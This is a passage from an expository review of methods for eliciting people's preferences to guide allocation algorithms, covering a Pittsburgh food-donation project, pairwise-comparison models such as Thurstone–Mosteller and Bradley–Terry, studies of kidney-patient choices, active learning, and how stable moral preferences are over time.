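Comparisons and scoring rules both limit stakeholders to judging the designers' options. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* objects to this, citing interviews with parents in San Francisco, where families could rank any of the district's 72 elementary schools. But a family without a car could hardly choose a school that no bus served. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but could not ask for them by ranking the existing schools.

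The paper also gives reasons to doubt that people have fixed preferences that a designer only has to record. Parents spent a lot of time on school tours and online research, and took advice from people they knew. White, well-off parents reported that their social circles strongly preferred the same few schools. Many parents struggled to make a list at all, but defended the finished list as the best reflection of their child's interests. A preference model could similarly make a hesitant answer look like a settled conviction.

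These objections apply less to the food project than to the schools. Its participants chose between invented organisations, while the parents were competing for real places for their own children. Some participants had a stake in the resulting policy, since eight came from organisations that receive the food. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* even cites the project as a good example of letting people influence how a system works and not only what they get from it. It also accepts that collecting preferences can help build trust where the people involved have roughly equal power.

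Still, each question in Pittsburgh allowed only two answers. A participant could not split the carload, draw lots or say that the charity needed more drivers. Someone who would toss a coin between two needy pantries had to pick one, and the program counted that pick as a preference.

### Priorities that no single case can show

In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) turn this kind of unease into a mathematical argument. They suppose that each person has several *priorities*, such as keeping drives short and making sure nobody goes without. Each priority is a standard for judging a decision rule as a whole, across all the cases it will decide, and is weighted by how much the person cares about it.

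Let *u*(*F*) stand for how well a rule *F* satisfies one priority. A comparison asks whether a particular donation should go to A or to B. The priority's support for A is then

*u*(*F* with this donation going to A) − *u*(*F* with this donation going to B),

where *F* settles what happens to all the other donations. For a priority such as short drives, the result is the same whatever happens to the other donations. Flanigan and Si call such priorities *separable*. Many ideas of fairness are not separable, because who should get this donation depends on who gets the rest.

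Their simplest example has two recipients and two goods. With food donations, a volunteer might care mostly that both pantries get something (weight 0.9) and slightly prefer the nearer one, pantry A (weight 0.1).

| Where the two donations go | Both pantries get something | Nearness | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both to A | 0 | 1 | 0.10 |
| First to A, second to B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| First to B, second to A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
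| Both to B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose we now ask the volunteer where the first donation should go, without mentioning the second. The best choice is whichever of A and B will not get the second donation. If the volunteer treats A and B as equally likely to get it, sending the first donation to A is worth 0.525 on average, and sending it to B is worth 0.475. The concern for fairness cancels out, and the whole difference of 0.05 comes from nearness. The same happens when we ask about the second donation without mentioning the first. A program that learns from these answers will model the volunteer as caring only about distance and will send both donations to A, which scores 0.10, when sharing them would have scored 0.95.

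Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out in this way, no method that relies only on such comparisons can recover its weight, however many answers it has. Other ideas of fairness do affect the answers, but a program that assumes separable priorities will misinterpret those answers. If the volunteer wants A to get 55% of the food and B 45%, the answers will lean towards A every time, and the program will again give everything to A.

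The food project avoided part of this problem through its choice of features. Two of them, the time since an organisation's last donation and its recent total, described what had happened in other cases. A participant who wanted an even distribution could therefore pick the organisation that had received less. But no feature recorded how much food a whole neighbourhood or racial group had received, so participants could not use the comparisons to ask for a fair share for each part of the city. The written rules had the same limit, because they too scored one organisation at a time.

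### Forcing an answer from someone who has none

Even separable priorities can pull a person in opposite directions. Distance may favour a nearby pantry while poverty favours a remote one, and the participant may not know which matters more. Flanigan and Si add up the weighted evidence for each option separately. A person is indifferent if both sums are small, and torn if both are large and nearly equal. A random utility model, such as the ones fitted in Pittsburgh, uses only the difference between the two sums. It therefore treats evidence of 0.45 against 0.40 the same as evidence of 0.05 against nothing, although the first person is torn and the second is nearly indifferent.

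To find out whether people feel torn, Flanigan and Si examined 20 interviews from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, in which participants talked through three choices between kidney patients. One participant, who had to choose between a patient who would live ten more years and had a dependent and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." Flanigan and Si found signs of indecision in 18 of the 20 interviews, and in eight of them on at least two of the three choices. But they counted hedging and self-correction as signs, and most people do both when they think aloud, so eight is probably a better guide than 18 to how many participants had serious trouble deciding.

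Forcing people to answer does harm if those who can't decide fall back on a habit that the statistical method doesn't account for. Flanigan and Si measured this harm in a simulation with 40 sets of true weights on five features and a learning program that made the standard assumptions. The table shows how much the learned rule lost, as a share of the range between the best and worst available choices.

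| What the simulated person does when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the recipient most similar to themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

On average, then, forced answers hardly affect the decisions. They distort the weights more, which were off by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. This matters if the designers show people the weights as a statement of those people's beliefs, as the researchers in Pittsburgh did.

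The simplest remedy is to let people say that they can't decide. In the simulations this also made learning faster, because an undecided answer shows that the two options are close in value. At a moderate level of indecision, the error in the weights after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.16 for forced answers, even when the forced answers contained only ordinary noise. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34. Distinguishing between being torn and being indifferent made almost no difference, so one extra button would be enough to cover both.

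These simulated people reported their indecision honestly, but Flanigan and Si warn that real people might use the button to avoid thinking. The program also picked each question for the information it would yield, whereas the Pittsburgh questions were random. The gain in practice could be much smaller, but a designer loses little by trying the button on a few participants first.

### Choosing a method

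Comparisons are the obvious choice when people can spare only an hour. People don't have to assign numbers, and a single session was enough for the food project to model even those who soon dropped out. Comparisons also show people trade-offs that are easy to overlook in the abstract, such as the one between poverty and distance when a very poor neighbourhood is an hour's drive away. But a model built in one session reflects a person's first thoughts, which can be contradictory, as V1's were about size.

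A written rule is better for people who hold a firm principle, and for features whose effect doesn't steadily rise or fall. Several participants in Pittsburgh thought that medium-sized organisations should come before both small and large ones, and a rule let them give those the most points. Lee and colleagues found that writing a rule took the same amount of time and attention as comparing pairs. Evidence from participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money, suggests that people will accept a harder task if it lets them express their views. In *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023), participants tried six kinds of ballot and felt that ranking projects or distributing points represented their preferences better. How well a ballot let them express themselves strongly predicted whether they recommended it, while how easy it was made no measurable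 difference.

Where people can give several hours, it makes sense to use both methods in turn, as Lee and colleagues did. Comparisons introduce the problem, writing a rule exposes contradictions, and further comparisons test the rule. The participant should then choose between the models, because a method's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will serve one person. The method that did better overall would have represented both V5 and R2 badly, because the trained model could not predict V5's answers and R2 rejected his own.

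If the features leave out a concern about the overall distribution, neither method can capture it. Flanigan and Si propose asking people to describe in their own words how the whole rule should behave, turning each priority into a formula, and then using comparisons to find out how much each one matters. The program could also prompt people for a reason after each comparison and add any new priority to the list. Flanigan and Si have not yet tried this with real participants, and a formula may distort what a person meant. People's reasons are easy to collect, however. The participants in Pittsburgh spent an hour explaining their choices aloud. The researchers used those explanations to study how people think, but trained the models only on which organisation each person picked.

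## Fitting a model to one person's answers

In the first session, each participant in Pittsburgh gave 40 to 50 answers, all about invented organisations. To cast that person's vote on a real donation, the program has to extend those answers to organisations the person never saw. It fits a random utility model to the answers by finding the feature weights that make those answers most likely.

### From features to a probability

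Lee and colleagues first rescaled every feature to run from 0 to 1. An option then becomes a list of numbers, *x* = (*x*₁, *x*₂, ...), and each person has a matching list of weights, β = (β₁, β₂, ...). The option's mean value for that person is

β·*x* = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + ...

Economists usually use such a value to represent what a person gains from an option. Here it represents how much good the person thinks the option would do, for instance for society.

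People are not perfectly consistent, so the model adds noise. Each time someone considers option *x*, they see the value β·*x* + ε, where ε is a fresh random number from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. They choose *x* over *y* if *x* looks better at that moment:

β·*x* + ε*ₓ* > β·*y* + ε*ᵧ*, which is the same as ε*ᵧ* − ε*ₓ* < β·(*x* − *y*).

The difference between two independent random numbers of this kind also follows a normal distribution. Its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so its standard deviation is √2. Dividing by √2 brings it back to the standard bell curve, which gives

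P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( β·(*x* − *y*) / √2 ),

where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal number falls below *z*. If the two options have the same mean value, the chance is one half. This is the Thurstone–Mosteller model, named after Louis Thurstone and Frederick Mosteller. Noothigattu and colleagues, whose linear form the food project adopted, give each option's noise a variance of ½, so the √2 disappears from their formula. This only changes the unit of measurement. The fitted weights become smaller by a factor of √2, and every prediction stays the same.

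In an invented example, a volunteer's model uses three features, each scaled so that 1 means a 60-minute drive, a 60% poverty rate or 12 weeks since the last donation.

| | Weight | Option *x* | Option *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel time | −6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Poverty rate | 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Weeks since last donation | 3 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Mean value** | | **1.7** | **0.4** |

For *x*, the sum is −1.2 + 2.0 + 0.9 = 1.7, and for *y* it is −3.6 + 2.8 + 1.2 = 0.4. Option *y* is poorer and has waited longer, but it is 36 minutes away, compared with 12 for *x*. The difference in value is 1.3, and 1.3/√2 is about 0.92. Since Φ(0.92) is about 0.82, the model predicts that the volunteer would choose *x* about 82% of the time.

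If we double all three weights, *x* still wins, but its chance rises to 97%. The ratios between the weights describe the volunteer's priorities, and their overall size describes how consistently the volunteer acts on them. A ranking uses only the ratios, so two people with the same priorities will cast identical votes even if one is less consistent than the other.

### Finding the weights

In practice the program knows the answers and has to work backwards to the weights. For any trial set of weights, the formula gives the probability of each answer the person gave. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of the whole set of answers, and the best weights are those that make it as large as possible. Because products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, the program minimises the sum of negative logarithms instead:

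Loss(β) = − Σ ln Φ( β·(chosen − rejected) / √2 ), added up over all the answers.

Lee and colleagues do this by gradient descent. The program starts with some set of weights, works out which small change would reduce the loss fastest, makes that change and repeats until the weights settle.

Suppose the program has reached the weights in the example, but the volunteer actually chose *y*. Those weights gave *y* a chance of only 18%, so the answer adds 1.72 to the loss, compared with 0.20 for *x*. Taken alone, with a step size of 1, the answer would move the weights from −6, 4 and 3 to about −5.6, 4.2 and 3.1. Distance would count for a little less, poverty and waiting for a little more, and the predicted chance of *x* would fall from 82% to 78%. If the volunteer had chosen *x*, the weights would have moved the other way by only about a fifth as much. Surprising answers therefore change the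 weights more than expected ones do, even when the person gave them by mistake.

The formula depends only on the differences between the two options. One of the project's eight features, the donation type, is the same for both recipients in a question, so it cancels out whatever its weight. For participants who did take donation type into account, the researchers fitted two models, one for each type. Each model was fitted to only about half the answers, but the predictions improved overall.

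### The Bradley–Terry alternative

The other common choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which has the same weights and features but a different curve:

P(*x* over *y*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−β·(*x* − *y*))).

This formula results if the noise on each option follows a Gumbel distribution instead of a normal one. A Gumbel distribution looks like a lopsided bell curve. With the weights in the example, the formula gives *x* a 79% chance. Refitting the weights would remove most of the difference from the normal model's figure, because the two formulas produce curves with almost the same shape.

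Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller differ more in how they treat answers that flatly contradict the model. Bradley–Terry limits how far one answer can pull the weights in a single step, while under Thurstone–Mosteller the pull keeps growing as the answer becomes more surprising. A careless click can therefore distort the weights more under Thurstone–Mosteller. Thurstone–Mosteller still predicted the Pittsburgh answers better overall than Plackett–Luce, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options.

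There is also a theoretical argument for Bradley–Terry. Suppose someone is twice as likely to pick the pantry as the shelter, and we add an after-school programme as an option. Under a principle called the choice axiom, they should still be twice as likely to pick the pantry as the shelter. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) prove in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* that among models of this general kind, only the Bradley–Terry curve is compatible with the axiom. They add that the result is interesting only if one believes the model. The ratio may well change if, for example, the after-school programme closely resembles the pantry and takes votes mainly from it.

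Bradley–Terry is still widely used. Freedman and colleagues used it to score types of kidney patient from pooled answers, and *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) fits it to the Moral Machine data on self-driving cars, with a separate set of 24 weights for each of 137 countries. That paper excludes countries whose model predicted fewer than half of its own training answers correctly, which is a weak test because random guessing would get about half of them right.

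### Ranking hundreds of organisations

Once the program has the weights, it calculates one mean value for each organisation and sorts the list. For 300 recipients, this takes 300 short sums instead of comparisons between all 44,850 possible pairs. Suppose the volunteer's model also has to rank two more organisations. One is very poor, 54 minutes away and has waited the full 12 weeks, with features (0.9, 0.9, 1.0). The other is well-off and around the corner, with features (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Their mean values are 1.2 and 0.1, so the order is *x*, the distant poor organisation, *y* and then the nearby well-off one.

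Each donation needs a new ranking because the donor's location changes and each delivery resets the recipient's time since its last donation. If *x* is 48 minutes from the next donor, its value falls from 1.7 to −1.9, and it would probably drop far down the list. In Pittsburgh, the program took an average of five seconds to produce its recommendations for each donation, including the rankings from everyone's models.

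Sorting discards the noise. Under the model, the volunteer would prefer *y* to *x* almost one time in five, but the ranking always puts *x* first. Sorting also removes any contradictions in the original answers. A participant might choose A over B, B over C and C over A, but a list sorted by value can't contain such a cycle.

### Why the food project kept linear models

A weighted sum represents a person's judgment only crudely. Every extra minute of driving lowers the score by the same amount, whether it is the fifth or the fiftieth, and poverty matters equally for near and distant organisations. Because the score changes in a straight line with size, the model also cannot rank medium-sized organisations first, as several participants in Pittsburgh wanted.

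Lee and colleagues therefore tried several alternatives. They trained each model on 86% of a person's answers and tested it on the other 14%.

| Alternative | What it adds | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Squared features | Can favour middle values | Captured people's views better in shape, but accuracy fell slightly |
| Products and powers of features, up to the fourth | Curves, and features that affect each other's importance | Accuracy fell with each higher power |
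| Ranking support vector machine | A different way of finding the boundary between wins and losses | Clearly less accurate |
| Decision tree | If-then rules | Fitted the training answers far too closely, even with limits on its size |
| One-layer neural network | In this version, nothing: it was still a weighted sum | Slightly better than the linear model with Gumbel noise |

The researchers attribute the curved models' failure to the small amount of data. A linear model with seven features has seven weights to fit. Adding all the squares and products of pairs raises this to 35, and including all terms up to the fourth degree raises it to 329, but most people had answered about 50 questions in the first session. With so many weights, a model can match the training answers by chance and then fail on new ones.

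The neural network's results are little help in judging whether a more complex model would have done better, because a network can learn curves only if it transforms its inputs in a non-linear way, and this one did not. The tests were also small. For someone with 50 answers, the 14% used for testing is seven answers, so each one changes that person's score by 14 percentage points. The project's appendix ranks the models but gives no accuracy figures for the rejected ones, so it is hard to judge how much less accurate each one was.

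Still, keeping the linear model was reasonable. Its held-out accuracy averaged 82% even for the eight people who dropped out early. It was also the easiest to explain to participants judging their own models, because a straight-line graph for each feature describes it completely. These results show that a linear model can predict a person's answers well after training on 50 of them, but not that people think by adding up weighted features.

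### How people say they choose between patients

*Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* studies people's thinking more directly, through interviews with 20 members of the American public. The researchers recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and interviewed them between January and July 2024. They asked each participant to imagine joining a hospital committee that was writing new rules for allocating kidneys. Participants first said which facts about a patient should count, and why.

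They then thought aloud about three pairs of patients. The profiles listed the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependents, obesity, weekly working hours after the operation, years on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The interviewer built the first pair around two features the participant had called relevant, with one feature favouring each patient. Everyone saw the same second and third pairs, which the researchers picked because people in an earlier study had found them difficult and often changed their answers. The 20 participants were divided on both, with 14 choosing patient A in the second pair and 12 in the third.

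Half of the participants used thresholds or treated a feature in some other non-linear way. Some counted time on the waiting list only after about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average. Others cared whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One said that losing a parent is so terrible for a child that they did not want to weigh one child's suffering against two children's.

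Many participants also simplified the problem by ignoring features. Most people thought working hours were irrelevant, which a linear model can express exactly with a weight of zero. But at least seven people ignored a feature they considered important when the two patients differed only slightly on it. A linear model counts even small differences on any feature with a nonzero weight, and several small differences can add up to change which patient it chooses.

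When the choice was hard, eight participants decided by a single prominent feature, such as years of life gained. Four gave each patient points for the features in their favour and compared the totals. One of these four counted three advantages for patient A and two for patient B, then noted that A's advantages mattered more anyway.

Linear models also have difficulty when one feature changes the importance of another. Two participants said that dependents mattered only if they were young, or if the patient was young enough for this to be likely. A linear model would misrepresent these people because it gives dependents the same weight whatever the patient's age. The study has a less convincing example, in which a participant said they had put more weight on waiting time in the third pair because the patients were closer on everything else. A linear model with fixed weights behaves the same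 way, because waiting time decides more cases when the other differences shrink.

The interviews also support weighted sums more than they first appear to. At the end, participants rated five descriptions of how they decide, including going with their gut and following if-then rules. Most said the best description was giving each feature a priority weight and comparing the totals, although they could say only which weights were larger, not give exact numbers. A linear model can also represent someone who cares only whether a patient has dependents, once the designer replaces the number of dependents with a yes or no. But people set different thresholds, so no single recoding suits everyone.

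These are people's own accounts of their reasoning, and the researchers acknowledge that they may leave out some influences. The researchers also chose two of the three questions for their difficulty, which probably encouraged shortcuts. Each person gave only three answers, so the researchers could not measure how many predictions a linear model would get wrong.

### Models that allow for thresholds

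Cousins and colleagues, a team that includes several of the same researchers, built a model to capture these habits. In what they call a *cognitively faithful* model, a decision has two stages. The person first edits each feature, for instance by ignoring it or turning a number into a yes or no. They then combine the edited features and choose the patient who comes out ahead. In the form that the team fitted,

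P(*x* over *y*) = σ( Σ [ *h*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) − *h*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ) ] ),

where *h*ᵢ is the person's editing rule for feature *i* and σ is an S-shaped curve such as the Bradley–Terry one. If every editing rule just multiplies the feature by a weight, this becomes the ordinary linear model.

The team derives this form from a few assumptions. The order in which the patients appear should make no difference. How likely someone is to choose A over B and B over C should determine how likely they are to choose A over C. The effects of changing each of two features separately should also determine the effect of changing both. Together with a technical condition, these assumptions imply that the person's choices follow a sum of separate scores. The team relaxes the last assumption to let one feature affect how the person edits the others, as when dependents matter only for young patients.

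To learn an editing rule, the program assigned a score to every value that the feature could take. In one of the datasets, patients had zero, one or two dependents, so the program learned three scores where a linear model would have learned a single weight. It adjusted the scores to fit the person's answers, but they could only rise or only fall as the feature increased. This restriction is reasonable for years of life gained, but it would have to be lifted for the participants in Pittsburgh who preferred medium-sized organisations. Where one feature could affect the others, the program chose that feature by testing each one on answers it had set aside. It also penalised large differences between the resulting sets of scores.

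The team tested the models on data from Boerstler and colleagues, who had asked people about 60 pairs of kidney patients a day for ten days. Removing repeated questions and sessions with failed attention checks left about 383 answers from each of 15 people in the first study and 330 from each of 40 in the second. The team also simulated five decision-makers who followed shortcuts reported in the interviews, with 1,000 answers each. The team trained every model on 70% of a person's answers and tested it on the rest.

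| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Linear model (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network with two hidden layers | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

For real people, the two-stage model gained at most one percentage point over the linear model. The gain of four points came from simulated people whom the team had programmed to use the shortcuts that the model was designed to learn. On the real data, the linear model also did much better than the decision tree and at least as well as the neural network, even though each person had given several times as many answers as most participants in Pittsburgh. This makes it less likely that the food project's linear models did best only because the researchers had so little data.

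The two-stage model does not capture every shortcut either. It had no advantage for one simulated person, who counted how many features favoured each patient. To such a person, having two more dependents counts the same as having one more. No set of scores can produce this, because the gap between zero and two dependents is always the sum of the gaps from zero to one and from one to two. For a similar reason, the fitted model can't represent a general practice of ignoring small differences, which at least seven of the interviewees followed.

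The two-stage model's advantage is in what it shows about a person. For one real participant, it predicted 78% of the answers and a linear model predicted 76%, a negligible difference. In both models, dependents and drinking mattered most. But the two-stage model also suggested that it mattered whether a patient had any dependents, not how many, and that years of life gained mattered only when the patient had none. A participant could agree with or object to these findings. Nobody has yet asked participants whether they do, and Cousins and colleagues say that studies with users should come next.

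Models with equal accuracy can also make different errors, and the difference can matter in a vote. Suppose a voter gives a patient two points for having any dependents and 0.8 points for each decade of life gained. This voter prefers a patient with one dependent and two decades to gain (3.6 points) to one with two dependents and one decade to gain (2.8 points). A linear model must add the same number of points for each dependent. If it adds one point, the totals become 2.6 and 2.8, and it picks the wrong patient. The model may get few cases wrong overall, but its mistakes will favour patients with more dependents. If many voters score dependents the way this voter does, these mistakes will not cancel out in the vote.

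Designers could therefore fit both kinds of model and look at the cases where the models disagree. A shortage of answers does not rule out the two-stage models. When trained on only 10 to 100 answers, they needed fewer answers than the others to reach high accuracy, most clearly for the simulated people.

### Choosing the next question

Another way to cope with a shortage of answers is to ask more informative questions. The questions in Pittsburgh were random, so the program learned almost nothing from some of the answers. If someone has always chosen the nearer organisation, there is little point in asking whether they would send food to a nearby poor one or a distant rich one. *Active learning* uses the answers so far to choose the next question.

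In *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024), Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues tested two versions of active learning. One asks about the pair for which the current model's prediction is least certain. The other, a Bayesian method, keeps track of many models that fit the answers so far and asks the question expected to narrow them down most. The researchers compared both with random questions on simulated people, who answered between 5 and 50 questions about options with 3 to 15 features. They checked each fitted model on 1,000 new comparisons.

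When a simulated person had stable linear preferences, both methods learned them faster than random questioning did. The Bayesian method also worked well with ordinary noise, which makes people answer inconsistently when two options are close in value. Even with a lot of this noise, the method did better than random questioning after as few as 20 answers.

Active learning helped much less when people changed their minds partway through. With five features, the Bayesian method recovered and overtook random questions within about 20 answers, even if the person had switched to entirely new weights. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 answers, both active methods often did no better than random questions and sometimes did worse. Active learning chooses each question based on earlier answers, so after a change of mind it keeps refining a description of the person that is no longer accurate.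 Random questions don't depend on earlier answers, so a change of mind doesn't make them less useful.

Active learning also lost most of its advantage over random questions when the program assumed the wrong kind of model. Some simulated people followed if-then rules while the program fitted linear weights. With many features, the Bayesian method was only marginally better than random questions after 30 answers, and with few features neither active method was any better. The advantage shrank as people relied on more facts that the program did not have. It almost disappeared when people's weights fluctuated from one question to the next.

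All of these people were simulated, and Keswani and colleagues call for experiments with real ones. But their results suggest that random questions were a sensible choice for the food project, because it had seven features to weigh, many participants revised their views after writing down a rule, and some thought in ways that no linear model could represent. The researchers suggest that a designer who expects early answers to be unreliable could discard them or give recent answers more weight. They also suggest reusing questions that proved informative about earlier participants.

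Even where active learning works, the test questions should be chosen at random. A program will score badly on the cases it picked as hardest to predict, and that score is a poor measure of how well it would predict the person's vote on an ordinary donation.

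## Checking whether people's answers are stable

A model that predicts a person's answers well during a study keeps voting long after the person has stopped answering questions. Some of the models that vote in Pittsburgh are based on a single hour of one person's comparisons, so using them assumes that the person would have given the same answers a week later.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who wants resources shared equitably among hospitals one day and wants to maximise the number of patients treated the next, although nothing relevant has changed. A survey that asks only once records only one of these views.

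### The same questions over two weeks

To find out how often this happens, Boerstler and colleagues recruited 30 people through Prolific for Study One and 82 for Study Two. Participants chose between pairs of kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, with 60 questions in each session. Six of the questions were repeated across sessions, appearing once per session in Study One and twice per session in Study Two. The program varied the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left to make the repetition harder to notice. The results cover the 19 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two who answered at least half of the questions.

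*Response stability* is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Boerstler and colleagues calculated it as the share of times a person chose the patient they picked more often. Someone who picks the same patient eight times out of ten is 80% stable, and an even split gives the lowest possible score, 50%.

In each study, three of the repeated questions were meant to be easy and three controversial. In the second controversial question listed for Study Two in the table, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependent and had waited five years, while patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards. Participants split almost evenly.

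| Repeated question | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Study One, three easy questions | 99% or more | 99% |
| Study One, two questions meant to be controversial | 92% | 94% and 95% |
| Study One, controversial question | 59% | 90% |
| Study Two, three easy questions | 99% or more | 99% or more |
| Study Two, first controversial question | 63% | 86% |
| Study Two, second controversial question | 53% | 86% |
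| Study Two, third controversial question | 72% | 88% |

Boerstler and colleagues report that people changed their answers to controversial questions about 10% to 18% of the time, though the averages for the four questions that really divided people imply 10% to 14%. Individuals varied much more. On the controversial questions in Study Two, some people always chose the same patient and others split their answers evenly. Only five of the 52 people gave the same answer every time on all six questions.

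The measure also overstates how stable people's answers are, because it counts whichever answer came up more often as the usual one. Someone who answered by coin toss would score about 62% on average after ten repetitions and 75% after two.

### Hard choices change more often

Careless clicking explains little of this instability. In Study Two a window asked participants to confirm each choice, and on the repeated questions they went back less than 2% of the time. Haste doesn't explain it well either, because people took longer over answers that departed from their usual one. On the question about patients A and B, the unusual answers took 13.7 seconds on average and the usual ones took 9.1. The number of features that differed also didn't seem to matter. In one of the easy questions the patients differed on five features, as they did in the controversial ones, and people were still 99% stable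 on it.

On the controversial questions, participants who saw less difference between the two patients changed their answers more often. Boerstler and colleagues measured this difference by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's answers and calculating the gap between the two patients' scores. The correlation between gap and stability was 0.43.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger follow-up by some of the same researchers, found the same pattern among 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, participants changed their answers to repeated questions between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when they found the question difficult. People who took more features into account also changed their answers more often.

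The pattern also appears outside moral questions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot responses, then compared them again three days later. They preferred the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had at first found one response only slightly better, they preferred it again in 17 of 29 comparisons.

When fitting a model, close questions are the most useful for learning how a person trades one feature against another, but people answer them the least reliably. Active learning will often pick these questions.

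### The limit on a model's accuracy

Instability also limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose a person gives their usual answer to a question 86% of the time, which we call a stability of 86%. A model with fixed weights always makes the same prediction for the same question, so it can match at most 86% of the person's answers, by predicting the usual one. More training data or a better formula cannot raise this limit. For a whole test, the limit is the average stability of the questions. If half the questions have a stability of 99% and half have 86%, the limit is 92.5%.

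Many studies instead ask a question twice and report how often the two answers agree. If the answers are independent, this happens with probability

*p*² + (1 − *p*)² = 0.74 + 0.02 = 0.76.

Someone who gives their usual answer 86% of the time repeats an earlier answer only 76% of the time, because the earlier answer is sometimes the unusual one. A model that always predicted the usual answer would be right 86% of the time, so agreement between a person's two answers is a useful benchmark but not an upper limit on a model's accuracy. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), which surveyed over 2,000 people so that others could build models of them, reports average agreement of about 82%, counting close numerical answers as partial agreement. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) describes models with an accuracy of 71.7% as reaching 87.7% of the human benchmark.

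Accuracy figures are therefore hard to interpret without a measure of stability. The trained models in Pittsburgh averaged about 83% accuracy, which is close to the best possible for people who give their usual answer 86% of the time but poor for people who do so 99% of the time. The kidney models that Cousins and colleagues tested predicted about 90% of answers, and some of the remaining 10% must be impossible for any model to predict. This may be one reason their more elaborate model did only slightly better than a linear one.

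The limit also complicates the aim of reproducing a real election. A person who wavers might vote differently on Monday than on Thursday, so the model has no single true vote to copy, and if it always votes the person's usual way, it is more consistent than the person.

### Do the priorities change too?

A changed answer does not prove that a person's priorities have changed. Under random utility models, people answer somewhat inconsistently when two options are close in value. In the version used in Pittsburgh, a gap in value of about 1.5 produces a stability of 86%, even though the weights stay fixed.

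To look for changes in the priorities themselves, Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each person's answers from each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of the pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable because 60 answers are not enough to determine a model exactly. To estimate how much disagreement this causes, the researchers fitted models to a simulated person who followed a fixed list of rules without error, and those models' predictions matched for about 88% of the pairs. The researchers take this difference as evidence that people change how they decide between sessions.

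This comparison is not quite fair, because the simulated person never wavered. A real person with fixed priorities still gives some unusual answers on close calls, and these shift the weights differently in each session. A simulated person who wavered as often as the participants would have been a better baseline.

Models of two different people agreed on about 74% of the pairs, only slightly less often than models of the same person's separate sessions. The gap would probably have been larger with equal amounts of data. The researchers trained each model in the comparison between people on all of that person's sessions, which made it less erratic than a model trained on one session.

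Keswani and colleagues have better evidence of real change. Two models of the same person agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Wavering alone would not produce this pattern, because it should be as common after two days as after ten. But the correlation was weak (−0.12), and the sessions spanned two weeks at most.

Some people are much harder to model than others. Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median twice, by the stability of their answers and by the stability of their models. Individually trained models erred 16 percentage points more often for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. In three of four tests, errors for the less stable group also became more common as the number of questions between the training session and the prediction grew. A single session may be enough to model the more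 stable participants, but models of the others go out of date within days.

### Noise or learning

When an answer changes, designers have to decide which answer to use. The earlier answer is the better guide if the participant was tired the second time, but the later one is better if they had thought harder about the problem. In the follow-up study, the people with stable answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that this could result from mental fatigue or from forming a clearer view, and that it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

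In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, four of the 20 participants changed their opinion about a feature within a single interview. When the interviewer asked for their reasons, two of them reconsidered whether dependents should matter. Another first said that a patient's working hours should not count, then began to use them as a sign of quality of life after the operation. The interviewers regard such changes as part of learning.

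Six of the 20 people said they were unsure about their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. Someone who has to guess a missing fact may guess differently next week and give a different answer, even if their values haven't changed. The counts are too small to show how common each explanation is. A conversation about reasons also probably prompts more rethinking than a survey does.

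Some people may also have no opinion to record. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) discusses this problem in the human ratings that companies use to train language models. It cites a 1964 study by Converse in which people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. The paper proposes excluding such answers or giving them less weight, and treating opinions that people form on the spot as weak evidence. In 18.6% of cases in one of its datasets, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful, so the inconsistent answers had not simply cancelled out.

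Removing people with unstable answers is harder to justify in a vote than when raters are supplying data, because stakeholders have a claim to be heard. The filter could also remove some of the most careful participants, because people who considered more features gave less stable answers.

### When people can toss a coin

Some people change their answers because they would rather not choose. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) gave two groups of Mechanical Turk workers the same 15 pairs of kidney patients. One group had to choose a patient, while the other could also answer "flip a coin". The second group gave that answer 275 times out of 930, or about 30%.

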